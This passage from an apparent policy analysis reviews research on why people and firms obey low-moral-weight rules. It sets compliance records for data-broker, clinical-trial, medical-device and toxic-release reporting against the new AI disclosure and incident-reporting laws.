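The experiments bear more directly on the reputational loss *R*, because the customers, voters and journalists who would impose it are much more like the participants. If they react to a missing disclosure statement as people reacted to the undeclared cash, the damage to a developer's reputation could exceed New York's penalty of $1,000 a day. The developer would then have a reason to register even if its own staff thought the form was pointless.

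## Surveys and behavioural studies of why people and firms obey

People often obey rules they think are pointless. They may fear a fine, want to keep the respect of their colleagues, or believe they should follow the law anyway. Compliance researchers usually sort these reasons into *calculated* motives (what a person stands to gain or lose), *social* motives (what other people will think), and *moral* or "normative" motives (what the person believes is right).

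People may obey a law for two quite different moral reasons. A driver may refuse to drink and drive because it could kill somebody, but renew a parking permit only out of respect for the law. Psychologists call the belief that an authority is entitled to obedience *legitimacy*. Legitimacy might lead people to file a required form even if hardly anyone sees a missed filing as wrong in itself.

### Perceived wrongness and legitimacy in surveys

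For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler asked 1,575 Chicago residents how often they broke six everyday laws, such as those on littering, noise and parking, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. According to Nadler's *Flouting the Law*, people obeyed more if they thought the forbidden conduct was wrong, and also if they thought the law in general was legitimate and deserved respect. The correlation between legitimacy and obedience was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in obedience. Most of that effect disappeared once the analysis allowed for other influences, including the fear of getting caught.

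Gao and Zhao (2019), in *Legitimacy versus morality*, added perceived wrongness to Tyler's model and tested it with an online survey of 1,000 drivers in Shanghai. In each of four groups of laws, covering public disturbance, ordinary traffic offences, distracted driving and illegal downloading, drivers' moral views predicted obedience more strongly than legitimacy or any other motive did. The effect of legitimacy was inconsistent. If company staff resemble these drivers, compliance with a registration rule has to depend on weaker motives, because the strongest one, a belief that breaking the rule is morally wrong, is missing.

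But these surveys compare people who hold different opinions of the same law. To show that people obey filing rules less, researchers would have to compare laws that most people take seriously with laws that most people don't, and the results can differ. Drivers who see nothing wrong with speeding may well speed more than other drivers. But hardly anyone has moral feelings about which tax form to use, yet nearly everyone uses the right one because the wrong one gains them nothing. People may also change their moral views to suit their habits, so that somebody who downloads films illegally comes to think it harmless.

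Two German experiments with 496 participants allow a rough comparison between offences. Participants said how likely they were to dodge a train fare, download a song illegally, speed, park illegally, drop litter in a nature reserve, or claim the full value of a laptop that had already broken before burglars stole it. They were most willing to commit the insurance fraud and least willing to drop litter. Fraud is a kind of lying, so on most accounts it is much closer to malum in se than littering is. But participants rated littering as the most serious of the six, and for every offence, a person's view of its seriousness was the best predictor of their willingness to commit it. Obedience probably depends on how wrong a breach seems to the people who have to comply, which may not match what a philosopher or a criminal lawyer would say.

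The participants also said they would obey far more often than financial self-interest alone would predict. For the fare and the insurance claim, their own estimates of the fine and the chance of detection implied that 94% should break the law on financial grounds, but far fewer said they would. Raising the potential gain made them slightly less willing to break the law, perhaps because it is harder to think well of yourself after a large fraud than a small one. They were describing what they would do in imaginary situations, so the real rate of offending could be higher.

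Researchers disagree about whether the chance of being caught or the severity of punishment does more to deter people. A meta-analysis by Pratt and colleagues (2006) found a correlation of −0.33 between the chance of detection and offending, but only −0.03 for the severity of punishment. In a Shanghai study, severity predicted obedience but the risk of getting caught did not. The meta-analysis draws on dozens of studies, so it is probably the better guide. If so, making missing reports easier to discover would increase AI incident reporting more than raising a $1 million fine would.

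### Following a rule because it is a rule

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that somebody who accepts a law does not weigh the arguments for and against it every time it applies, because the lawmaker has already done so. If people treat laws this way, even a rule with little moral content could be widely obeyed. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) tested this idea online with 784 Americans.

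Each participant chose between taking 60 cents and taking 50 cents. The choice also gave a stranger either 10 cents or 50 cents, and chance determined which option was better for the stranger. Before choosing, participants could look up, either free or for one cent, what the stranger would get. Some saw a written request from the experimenters to take the 60 cents, others saw one to take the 50 cents, and the rest saw none. The instructions reminded people that they were free to ignore the request.

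Of those who chose without looking, 86% took the larger amount when there was no request, 97% when the experimenters asked them to, and about 35% when the experimenters asked them to take the smaller one. Among participants who had looked and knew that taking 50 cents would leave both people worse off, about 21% took it when asked, compared with 3% of those who received no request.

Participants were responding to a researcher's request rather than a law, and only ten cents was at stake. Hoeft and colleagues reply that real laws carry more authority and so should have a stronger effect. That is plausible for inexpensive duties such as filing a disclosure statement, but much less so for an incident report that could cost a company millions of dollars in lost business. Hoeft and colleagues also infer that a fine should produce more compliance than a tax of the same size, because only a fine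 implies an obligation. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement might therefore increase compliance more than the amount alone would.

Less encouragingly, the share of participants in the experiment who looked up the stranger's payoff fell from 32% to 25% when they were asked to make a particular choice, whichever choice it was. (The comparison between the two requests had only about an even chance of detecting a difference, so their effects may have differed.) People who had a rule to follow were less curious about whom their choice might hurt. Similarly, an employee of an AI company who finds that a theft of model weights falls outside the statutory definition may never ask whether anyone needs a warning.

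People also differ in how readily they excuse rule-breaking. *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (Feldman, 2025) describes a scale that Feldman, Adam Fine and others developed to measure this. It covers excuses such as not knowing the law, the cost of obeying, everyone else breaking the rule, and the authorities having made it unfairly. People who accepted more of these excuses were more willing to commit minor offences, even after the researchers allowed for fear of punishment and social norms. In a survey of 716 law students in the Netherlands, the United States, Israel and China, the sense of a duty to obey the law did not differ significantly between countries. If company lawyers feel a similar duty wherever they trained, an AI reporting law starts with some support from those who advise on it.

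A badly designed law might also weaken support for other laws. Nadler had 98 students read news stories about laws on property seizure, income tax and landlords' searches of flats. Half read versions that made the laws look reasonable, and the others read versions that made them look unjust. In what seemed to be a separate study, the students then estimated how likely they were to commit unrelated offences, such as parking illegally or copying software. Those who had read about unjust laws rated themselves more likely to offend, a small to medium effect (*d* = 0.41).

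But the effect was not reliable. Nadler next showed 228 students a true story about a man who walked away while his friend attacked a child. Some read that the bystander went to prison, and others that he escaped punishment. The students then acted as jurors in the trial of a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart and faced life imprisonment if convicted. Nadler expected those who had read about the unpunished bystander to defy the judge's instructions and acquit more often, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall. A difference between men and women appeared only when Nadler split the sample afterwards.

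More recent laboratory and field experiments in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* may explain why such effects appear only sometimes. People who saw somebody break one norm became more likely to break another, mainly when the two norms seemed similar. The duties in an AI law are very similar, since one statute imposes them on the same few companies. A developer that thinks the incident definition is absurd may therefore take the rest of the act less seriously, but is unlikely to start breaking unrelated laws, such as those on tax.

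### Managers who decide for a company

Companies, too, obey more than the expected fines can explain. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who described it in 1988. In the reporting model, the extra compliance must come from the reputational loss *R* or the moral motive *m*.

Studies of small businesses support both explanations. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) found that moral and social motives did as much as calculated ones to make Danish farmers follow environmental rules. *Compliance Motivations* (May, 2004) stresses good intentions and a sense of obligation among American homebuilders, rather than fear of the consequences of a violation. But a farmer or builder often makes the decision personally, so these businesses are closer to the individuals in Tyler's survey than to a company with thousands of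 staff.

Winter and May also found that farmers' awareness of the rules was critical to their compliance. The lawyers at a large AI developer know about the reporting laws, but an engineer who notices strange behaviour in a log may not. Under New York's reasonable-belief test, the engineer's ignorance could cause the company to miss the reporting deadline before any lawyer hears of the incident.

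Social motives for obeying the law depend on other people noticing what a firm does. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009) list three influences from earlier research: the likelihood of legal punishment, managers' commitment to obeying the law, and "social license" pressures, or the risk of a hostile public reaction. They studied American trucking, where, as their title indicates, norms and social pressure were not enough to secure good environmental performance. Few people could name a trucking company that pollutes more than its competitors. Large AI developers are much more visible, but a smaller developer that sells only to other businesses may be more like the trucking companies, and the state AI acts do not expose it to fines either.

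Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013) ran the closest test of moral salience in companies, reported in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*. They gave 161 managers and employees short stories about a manager who breaks environmental law. In one story, the manager ignores an order from the environmental regulator, with no indication of whether this affects pollution. In the other, the manager deliberately releases a toxic substance into a local waterway at levels far above the permit's limit. After each story, respondents rated how likely they were to do the same.

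| Story | Responses | "No chance at all" | At least some chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the regulator's order | 113 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Releasing the toxic substance | 124 | 82.3% | 17.7% |

Respondents were more than twice as likely to leave open the possibility of committing the technical offence as of poisoning a river. The theory about mala prohibita predicts this difference. Still, more than half ruled out even the technical offence. Moral weight may not explain the whole difference, since respondents might expect a heavier punishment for poisoning a river. The technical offence also involved ignoring a direct order, which is more defiant than forgetting a form, so the result doesn't show how managers would treat an ordinary filing deadline.

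The sample is another weakness. Only two of the 48 large manufacturers the researchers approached ended up in the study, and about 12% of the people on a separate mailing list responded. Managers who answer surveys about environmental crime are probably more law-abiding than those who don't. That would make both percentages in the last column too low, but it would not necessarily affect the gap between them.

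A 1996 study by Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson used stories about price-fixing, bribery, fraud and pollution to examine how moral and calculated motives combine. People who thought an act clearly wrong tended to refuse whatever the penalty, so threats of punishment mattered mainly to those whose moral objection was weak.

If this is right, fines are most useful where people feel the least moral pressure to comply. That is encouraging for registration, because officials can easily notice a missing name and impose the fine. By contrast, many employees would refuse to help conceal an incident that injured someone, even if there were no fine. An incident of deception that hurt nobody is more difficult. Staff may see little wrong in leaving it out of a report, and outsiders have almost no chance of discovering the omission, so neither conscience nor fear of a fine is a strong motive to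 report it.

Grasmick and Green (1981), in *Deterrence and the Morality Committed*, argued that the threat of legal punishment deters people at every level of moral commitment, against the view that it matters only to people without scruples. They interviewed 400 randomly chosen adults in a city in the American Southwest about eight offences, including theft, illegal gambling and tax cheating. This disagreement may come partly from how researchers measure willingness to offend. Somebody who already answers "no chance at all" cannot give a lower answer when the threat increases, so deterrence will seem not to work on the most scrupulous people even if they would notice a heavier penalty.

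Creating a moral motive is harder than finding one that already exists. Feldman notes that moral views look important in surveys and laboratory experiments but have shown no advantage in field experiments. In a randomised trial by the criminologist Barak Ariel, the tax authority sent some companies letters with a moral appeal and others letters that threatened penalties. Neither kind significantly improved tax reporting. This trial is more relevant here than most because it studied companies, and it suggests that letters to AI developers about their civic duty would probably have little effect.

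### What a compliance department changes

Researchers give managers stories in which one person decides whether to break the law, but filing at a large company seldom depends on one person's decision. A compliance officer puts the disclosure statement's renewal date in a calendar, a lawyer checks the form, and an executive signs it. None of them has to feel that failing to file would be wrong. The company needs a reason to set up this system, but not a new reason for each filing.

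Corporate compliance programmes are probably the best argument against expecting low compliance with AI registration rules, though the argument applies less well to small firms. In the two large manufacturers that Simpson and colleagues studied, all respondents reported a code of ethics, 91% reported mandatory ethics training and 99% reported an anonymous hotline. Among respondents from a mailing list, who mostly worked in far smaller organisations, the figures were 63%, 20% and 10%. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford a lawyer, but it may not think to hire one for registration until after a deadline has passed.

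Managers' accounts of their work are also consistent with compliance through routine. *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* draws on interviews with 59 top and middle managers at three large American manufacturers. They seldom thought about deterrence when making ethical choices at work. When they did consider legal penalties, they thought of embezzlement, bribery or theft by employees, rather than offences committed for the company's benefit. *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime* likewise describes companies as less sensitive to the threat of legal sanctions than one would expect of profit-seeking organisations. If managers rarely calculate the expected fine, a calendar reminder may improve punctual filing more than a larger penalty would.

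Companies cannot tell from a calendar whether an incident has happened, however. The deception category especially leaves room for judgement, and a company that would lose customers by reporting will want its lawyers to find a reading that excludes the episode. Interpreting a threshold narrowly is ordinary legal work, so the lawyers need not feel that they are helping anyone break the law. Respect for the law does not prevent this, since everyone involved can sincerely believe that the company has complied. Hoeft and colleagues cite a theory that people seek out information when it is likely to reduce their obligations. A company that keeps asking for second opinions until one suits it would be an example.

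Hierarchy can further weaken the moral motive to comply. Simpson and colleagues cite research showing that managers tend to obey superiors even when told to break the law, especially middle managers, who carry out orders but have little say in them. One senior executive who wants to keep an incident quiet may therefore prevail over several subordinates who think the company should report it.

Yet a large company also contains many people who could object, and any one of them could tell the authorities. Suppose that 20 employees know about a concealed incident, which can come to light only if one of them reports it outside the company. If each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the detection rate is about 18%. If the incident is disturbing enough to raise each person's chance to 5%, the detection rate is about 64%. Employees' consciences can thus affect the company's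 decision even if its executives have no moral motive, because the executives have to worry that someone will report the incident.

The change alters the result of the reporting model. In the earlier example, under strict liability and a 10% detection rate, the firm reported only if concealment put at least $19.5 million of reputation at risk. At a 64% detection rate, about $2.2 million is enough. The real effect would be smaller if colleagues talked one another out of reporting, or if managers responded by letting fewer people know about incidents.

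Simpson and colleagues found that the most effective deterrents were credible legal sanctions and the prospect that people within the firm would find out, with consequences for the offender's job and for the respect of business associates. They cite research on 788 American firms accused of financial misrepresentation, in which 93% of the executives identified as legally responsible lost their positions. Those cases involved serious fraud, and a company is unlikely to dismiss anyone for filing a disclosure statement a week late. But an executive who hides an injury from the regulator could lose their career, even if the fine is trivial for the company.

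## Compliance records for reporting and registration duties outside AI

California's Delete Act of 2023 requires data brokers, which buy and sell information about people who have never been their customers, to register every year and to post figures on how many people asked them to delete data, stop selling it, or take certain other steps. In August 2025, about six weeks after the deadline, researchers checked the websites of all 522 brokers on the state's register. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Without Remedy* that only 9% had met all the transparency requirements. About 53% had posted figures for the two most common types of request, deletion and opting out of sale, and 45% had posted no figures at all.

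This result is roughly what we would expect if people neglect duties with little moral weight, since few people would feel guilty about leaving a statistic off a web page. But California also has no fine for leaving it off, which might explain the result just as well.

### Brokers that registered and brokers that did not

The 9% figure is based on a strict test, which a broker fails if it leaves out one type of request. The 53% figures are based on a more lenient test and may overstate compliance. The researchers found that 44% of brokers had posted figures for the wrong year or for a year that nobody could verify, and 7% had posted totals that did not add up.

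The sample excludes brokers that never registered, which are probably the least law-abiding, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Vermont, Oregon and Texas also have registers, according to *Let My Data Go* (2026). Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a comparison of four state registers in which hundreds of brokers appeared in one state's register but not in another's, though some of them may not have had to register in both states.

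A data broker that fails to register in California faces a fine of $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year. The registration fee is $6,600, according to *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025). On these two sums alone, registering would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of a full year's fine was above about 9%. But registration also brings a duty to delete data. Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to act on deletion requests that Californians can send to every broker on the register at once. A broker that stays off the register avoids those requests and keeps the data it sells. Registration in New York or Illinois places no comparable burden on an AI developer, so a developer has less reason to stay off the list.

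The brokers' duty to post figures on deletion requests carries no fine, and neither does the duty of smaller AI developers to report incidents under the state acts. The brokers' record suggests that many firms will ignore a duty that carries no fine. The comparison is loose, because a report about a dangerous model matters more than a count of deletion requests.

It also seems unlikely that brokers failed to post their figures because they lacked them. When they registered in 2026, they had to give the privacy agency their 2024 figures, which they should have posted online by July 2025. For 43.5% of the 457 brokers the researchers could match across the two sources, the register contained a figure that had been missing from the website. Some of these figures may be zeros that the agency entered where brokers left blanks, as it did in the previous year's register.

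### Clinical trial results

The duty to report the results of clinical trials has much more moral weight. Patients take risks in trials partly so that doctors can learn from the results, and doctors who see only the successful trials may prescribe a drug that doesn't work. A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many trials to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. A rule that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day.

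In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) downloaded the whole register and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted 40.9% of them on time and 63.8% at all. The median time to submission was 424 days, 59 more than the law allowed. By September 2019, the share that complied had not risen for more than a year.

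The latest official figure is only a little better. The FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law have no results on the register, so about 70% have some. The two estimates use different methods, and some trials in the newer one have had many more years to report, so the real improvement since 2019 may be small.

DeVito and colleagues put the fines the FDA could have imposed for unreported trial results by September 2019 at over $4 billion, and knew of none that it had imposed. The maximum is now $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. A year's delay could cost a sponsor about $5.5 million, more than five times California's cap for one violation of its AI act. In practice, the agency mostly sends letters. Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since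 2021 in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, and the table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

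In the reporting model, the detection rate *d* for missing trial results is close to 1 because anyone can search the register, but the chance of a penalty after detection, *q*, is close to zero, so the product of the two is also close to zero. This weakens the argument that AI developers will register because officials can easily notice a missing name, since the officials may then do nothing or only send a letter.

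On-time reporting varied widely among sponsors, even though almost none risked a fine. After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and similar sponsors. Sponsors with the most registered trials had almost twelve times the odds of those with the fewest. US government agencies complied in only 31.4% of cases, the lowest rate of any group. DeVito and colleagues think experience and good internal procedures may explain the better results. If so, large AI developers with compliance departments would also have an advantage.

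However, once a trial was overdue, its results were more likely to stay missing if a company had sponsored it. This may be because universities are often late through disorganisation and eventually catch up, while a larger share of companies' missing results are withheld deliberately. The data are not enough to confirm this.

### When the results are bad

Disclosure can hurt the sponsor of a failed trial. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares trials of neuropsychiatric drugs from before and after the 2007 law applied. Before the law applied, sponsors published all 72 positive trials. Of the 29 trials that were not positive, they left 10 unpublished and published 7 with a misleading interpretation. This is strong evidence that sponsors hid unfavorable results when the law allowed it.

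After the law applied, sponsors registered and reported results for all 41 trials, including the six that were not positive. So a filing duty can apparently overcome a strong motive to conceal, even without fines. However, these sponsors were all seeking FDA approval for a drug, and 78% of the results were reported within 30 days of the approval. The sample also includes only approved drugs. A company that has abandoned a drug no longer needs anything from the agency for it, and may have more to hide.

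Trial results can take a long time to appear even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that, among clinical trials with posted results, the results took an average of 841 days to reach the register in 2016 and 1,226 days in 2020. Some of this delay is legal, because a sponsor can apply to postpone reporting while a product awaits approval.

Compliance on a European clinical trial register is much higher when the regulator controls something the sponsor wants. Sponsors enter a trial's registration details when they apply for permission to run it, and they owe the results after it ends. A recent analysis of 234 trials whose results were due found more than 99% of the expected registration data but complete results for only 42% of the trials, according to STAT's *A key European clinical trial registry lacks complete and timely results*. Some of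 the other sponsors had filed incomplete results. The problems included summaries with no participant numbers, redacted data and missing versions for lay readers, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026).

Trial sponsors filed more of the registration details than of the results, although both are paperwork and patients have much more reason to care about the results. If moral weight were the main influence on compliance, sponsors would have filed more of the results. They probably filed more of the registration details because they could not start a trial without them. New York and Illinois ban AI developers from operating without a disclosure statement, but developers need no official's permission to release a model, so the ban will have the same effect only if the state enforces it.

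### Medical devices and workplace injuries

Medical device manufacturers probably have the duty most like AI incident reporting. They generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, checked the dates on more than 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, and more than two thirds of the late reports arrived over six months after the manufacturer learned of the event, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*. Nearly 30% of all the reports were late or had missing or invalid dates (Schneider, 2025, *Study*).

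About 70% of the reports were therefore on time and properly dated. This is higher than the percentage for trial results, but the two measure different things. DeVito and colleagues started from a list of trials that owed results, so they could count the missing ones, whereas Everhart and colleagues started from reports that manufacturers had filed. Injuries that manufacturers learn of but never report are missing from the database. The share of incidents that manufacturers report on time must therefore be lower than 70% unless many of the undated reports were punctual, and nobody can tell from these data how much lower. California's yearly summary of AI incidents will have the same limitation.

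About 2.87 million of the reports, nearly two thirds, concerned malfunctions rather than deaths or injuries, so manufacturers do report many events in which nobody was hurt. An AI company's duty to report a deceptive model is similar, although a deceptive model is harder to recognise than a broken pump. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. Lateness would probably be more evenly spread if the whole industry thought the deadline was trivial. The pattern suggests poor procedures or a deliberate policy at particular companies, although the three may simply sell more devices than their competitors.

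Manufacturers depend on doctors to tell them or the FDA about problems. In a survey reported in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, 67% of doctors said they would probably report a harm linked to a drug or device to the FDA, but only 49% thought the average doctor in their specialty would. When asked why they might not report, 68% said they did not know how, 68% said they lacked time, and 55% said they did not know that they should. The doctors gave these reasons even more often for their colleagues, whom they had less need to protect, so they may not have been claiming ignorance just to avoid admitting indifference. An AI developer might similarly miss an incident because a customer's staff did not know whom to tell.

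Workplace injury reports are easier to check. American employers must keep a log of most work injuries that need more than first aid, and must tell the federal safety regulator about a death within eight hours. An employer may prefer a short log because a long one can attract inspectors. But an injured worker knows about the injury, and may visit a hospital and claim compensation, so an investigator can compare the log with records outside the employer's control. If an AI model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the only record may be in the developer's own files.

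### Toxic releases and the violators with little to hide

Since the late 1980s, American factories that handle large enough amounts of certain chemicals have had to report their releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) studied Minnesota factories in 1991 to find out whether those that failed to report were evading the law or did not know about it.

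Nobody has a complete list of violators, because the authorities catch only some of them. Brehm and Hamilton therefore used a statistical model to jointly estimate which facilities the law covered, which of those broke it, and which violators the authorities caught. Variables linked to a firm's likely ignorance of the rules explained violations better than variables linked to its motive to evade them. Violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxins.

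If firms mainly stayed silent to hide pollution, the worst polluters would probably be the typical violators. Still, the evidence for ignorance is indirect, because Brehm and Hamilton inferred it from facilities' characteristics and did not ask managers what they knew. A small facility may be less likely to know the rule, but it also has fewer staff to fill in the form and may expect inspectors to ignore it. The programme was also only a few years old in 1991. Large AI developers are very unlikely to be ignorant of the new laws, so ignorance is a more relevant explanation for start-ups that have just crossed the compute threshold.

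Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when a firm fails to disclose a sanction against it, because a manager might not have known the disclosure rule but would certainly have known about the sanction. University of Arkansas' *Accounting Study Reveals Firms' Failure to Disclose Environmental Sanctions* describes a study of whether companies disclosed, as rules required, sanctions that the US Environmental Protection Agency had imposed on them between 1996 and 2006. Many did not. The size of the penalty influenced whether they did, as did a 2002 law that tightened financial reporting after several corporate scandals.

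### How the duties differ

The table compares the duties for which researchers have measured compliance. The last three columns cover features that could affect compliance regardless of how morally important people consider the duty.

| Duty | Share performed | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does disclosure hurt the firm? | Is the rule clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California brokers: post figures on requests | 9% in full; about 53% for the commonest types | Yes, if the broker has registered | Slightly; figures may reveal refusals | Partly; the two sets of figures cover different years |
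| US trials: submit results | 40.9% on time in 2019; about 70% ever in 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the results are bad | Mostly, since 2017 |
| EU trials: enter registration details | Over 99% of the data | Yes | Little | Yes |
| EU trials: submit full results | 42% | Yes | Yes, if the results are bad | Mostly, though "complete" requires some judgement |
| US device makers: report incidents within 30 days | About 70% of filed reports on time and properly dated | Late reports yes, missing ones rarely | Yes | The deadline is clear; whether the device was at fault may not be |

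Toxic release reports resemble device reports in that outsiders cannot easily tell which factories must file one, and a large release can embarrass the company. The thresholds are also technical enough that a small firm could honestly misjudge whether it has to file.

An AI disclosure statement is most like the European registration details, since it is visible, clear and harmless to the firm. An AI incident report is most like a device report, but the definition of a reportable incident is less settled. The incident report matters more morally, but if visibility and harm to the firm affect compliance more than moral importance does, developers will comply better with the disclosure duty.

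### Comparing filing with doing

Low filing rates do not show that firms neglect filing because it lacks moral weight, since the same firms might neglect their other duties too. Testing this requires comparing compliance with filing duties to compliance with a substantive duty in the same industry, such as a duty to treat people properly or make something safe.

The broker audit allows a fairly direct comparison between the procedural duty to post request counts and the duty to handle the requests themselves. Gueorguieva and colleagues also tested how a sample of 250 brokers handled consumers' requests, and weighted the results to represent all 522. While 88% offered some way to ask for deletion and 84% offered a way to opt out of sale, about 53% had posted the number of requests of each type. By stricter measures, 28% had no detected violation in handling requests, and 9% posted everything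 they should have. Brokers did worse on the procedural duty by both sets of measures, as the theory about mala prohibita predicts.

But the two duties also differ in other ways. California can fine a broker $200 a day for deleting data late but not for failing to post figures. Consumers who want their data deleted will notice a missing form, while hardly anyone looks for a broker's annual statistics. Having a form also does not prove that a broker deletes anything. Brokers that posted figures said they had fulfilled more than 80% of most types of request, but the figures were self-reported and came from the more compliant brokers.

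Brokers also comply poorly with substantive privacy rules. The audit found that 43% did not let consumers use all six of their legal rights, and 37% demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. In March 2026 the state fined Ford, the car manufacturer, $375,703 for the same practice. The industry's poor compliance probably reflects broader problems than a low regard for paperwork.

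The pharmaceutical industry may be another case in which firms do better on substantive duties than on reporting. When the FDA approves a drug, it may require further studies, often to check safety, or the manufacturer may commit to them. Manufacturers completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs, according to RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. By comparison, about 70% of the trials covered by the reporting law have any results on the register.

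But the 70% includes universities and small sponsors, while the nine in ten covers only manufacturers of approved drugs, so the gap could come entirely from who owes each duty. A fairer comparison is with the sponsors of the approved neuropsychiatric drugs, who reported all 41 of their trials. That sample is small and older, but it gives no sign that such companies comply less with duties to file than with duties to take other action.

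### What could explain the missing filings

Ignorance can't explain much of the brokers' failure to post figures, since all 522 had registered under the act that requires them to do so. A few may have known about the duty to register but not the duty to post. Ignorance explains more of the failure to report toxic releases, although Brehm and Hamilton could not fully separate it from the burden of filing on a small business.

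The effect of ambiguity on compliance is easier to test where a regulator has clarified a rule. DeVito and colleagues cite two studies from before the trial-reporting rule was clarified. A 2012 study found that only 22% of trials had reported, and a 2015 study found that 13.4% had done so on time. The later figure of 40.9% is not directly comparable, because the early studies included trials that the law did not cover, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real. Even with clear rules, most sponsors reported late or not at all. Brokers did face confusing instructions, since the figures for the register and the figures for the website covered different years. That could explain why some brokers published wrong figures, but it does not easily explain why others published none.

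Small organisations may do worse partly because of cost. Brokers owned by a larger company were more likely to post figures, and the largest trial sponsors did far better than the smallest. However, large organisations also differ from small ones in their lawyers, reputation and knowledge of the rules, and none of these studies can separate the effects of those differences from the effect of cost.

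Weak enforcement is consistent with the low compliance rates for both brokers and trials. But it cannot explain why compliance differed among trial sponsors who all faced almost no risk of a fine. Something else must also matter, such as internal procedures, reputation or conscience.

Experts disagree about how much of the failure to report clinical trial results is deliberate. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Wicks and Clissold, who write about FDA law, replied that in their experience the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who should report. Industry lawyers have some reason to prefer the innocent explanation, but the commissioner, who had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, also had reason to sound severe.

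Reminders are a rough test of whether people fail to report because they forgot or because they are hiding something, since a reminder should mainly help those who forgot. In early 2018, sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the European trials whose results were due. The European Medicines Agency then contacted sponsors directly, and CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* describes the effort as a success. In the United States, a campaign group wrote to 39 sponsors with poor records, and their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17% in about three months, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis*. Neither effort had a control group. Sponsors contacted by a regulator also learn that it is watching them, so the European improvement could reflect fear as well as the reminder itself.

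None of these studies measured whether the people responsible thought failing to file was wrong, so none can show how much moral salience contributed. The device database could support a better test, because manufacturers generally have the same 30 days to report a death as to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and they report both to the same regulator. If moral weight improves compliance, they should report deaths more punctually. A researcher would still have to account for lawsuits, since a death is more likely to bring one, and that gives the manufacturer's lawyers a separate reason to get the date right or to dispute whether the device was to blame.

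## What AI developers have filed and published under the new laws

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has required any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The Commission could not fine companies for failing to do so until 2 August 2026. Summaries should have appeared throughout that first year if respect for the law was enough to make developers comply, but mostly shortly before 2 August 2026 if developers were waiting for the fines.

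For at least seven months, researchers could find no summaries from the leading developers. Those developers then published many in the few weeks before the fines began. Fear of fines is probably a large part of the explanation, but other things changed over the same period.

### What a training summary contains

The AI Office released the official template, a six-page form, on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. For each of text, images, audio and video, the developer ticks one of three size bands. It then states whether it used public datasets, licensed data, private data from third parties, its own crawlers (programs that copy web pages), data from its users, or AI-generated data. The developer must also name large public datasets and summarise the web domains it crawled most.

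A company that knows its own data can fill this in without much work. An honest list of websites could still be expensive, because it would help copyright holders decide whom to sue. In the reporting model's terms, the filing cost *c* is low, but the harm from disclosure *h* may be high and depends on how much detail the company gives.

### The first seven months

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) is an opinion piece by two digital policy researchers. As of 9 December 2025, they had seen no meaningful summary of the training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral 3, the three models the title refers to. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released these models after the duty to publish such summaries began. OpenAI had described GPT-5's training data in one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers.

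All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for model providers, and Open Future argues that signing committed them to publishing summaries. If so, they were neglecting a promise as well as a legal duty, but the promise seems to have had little effect on whether they published.

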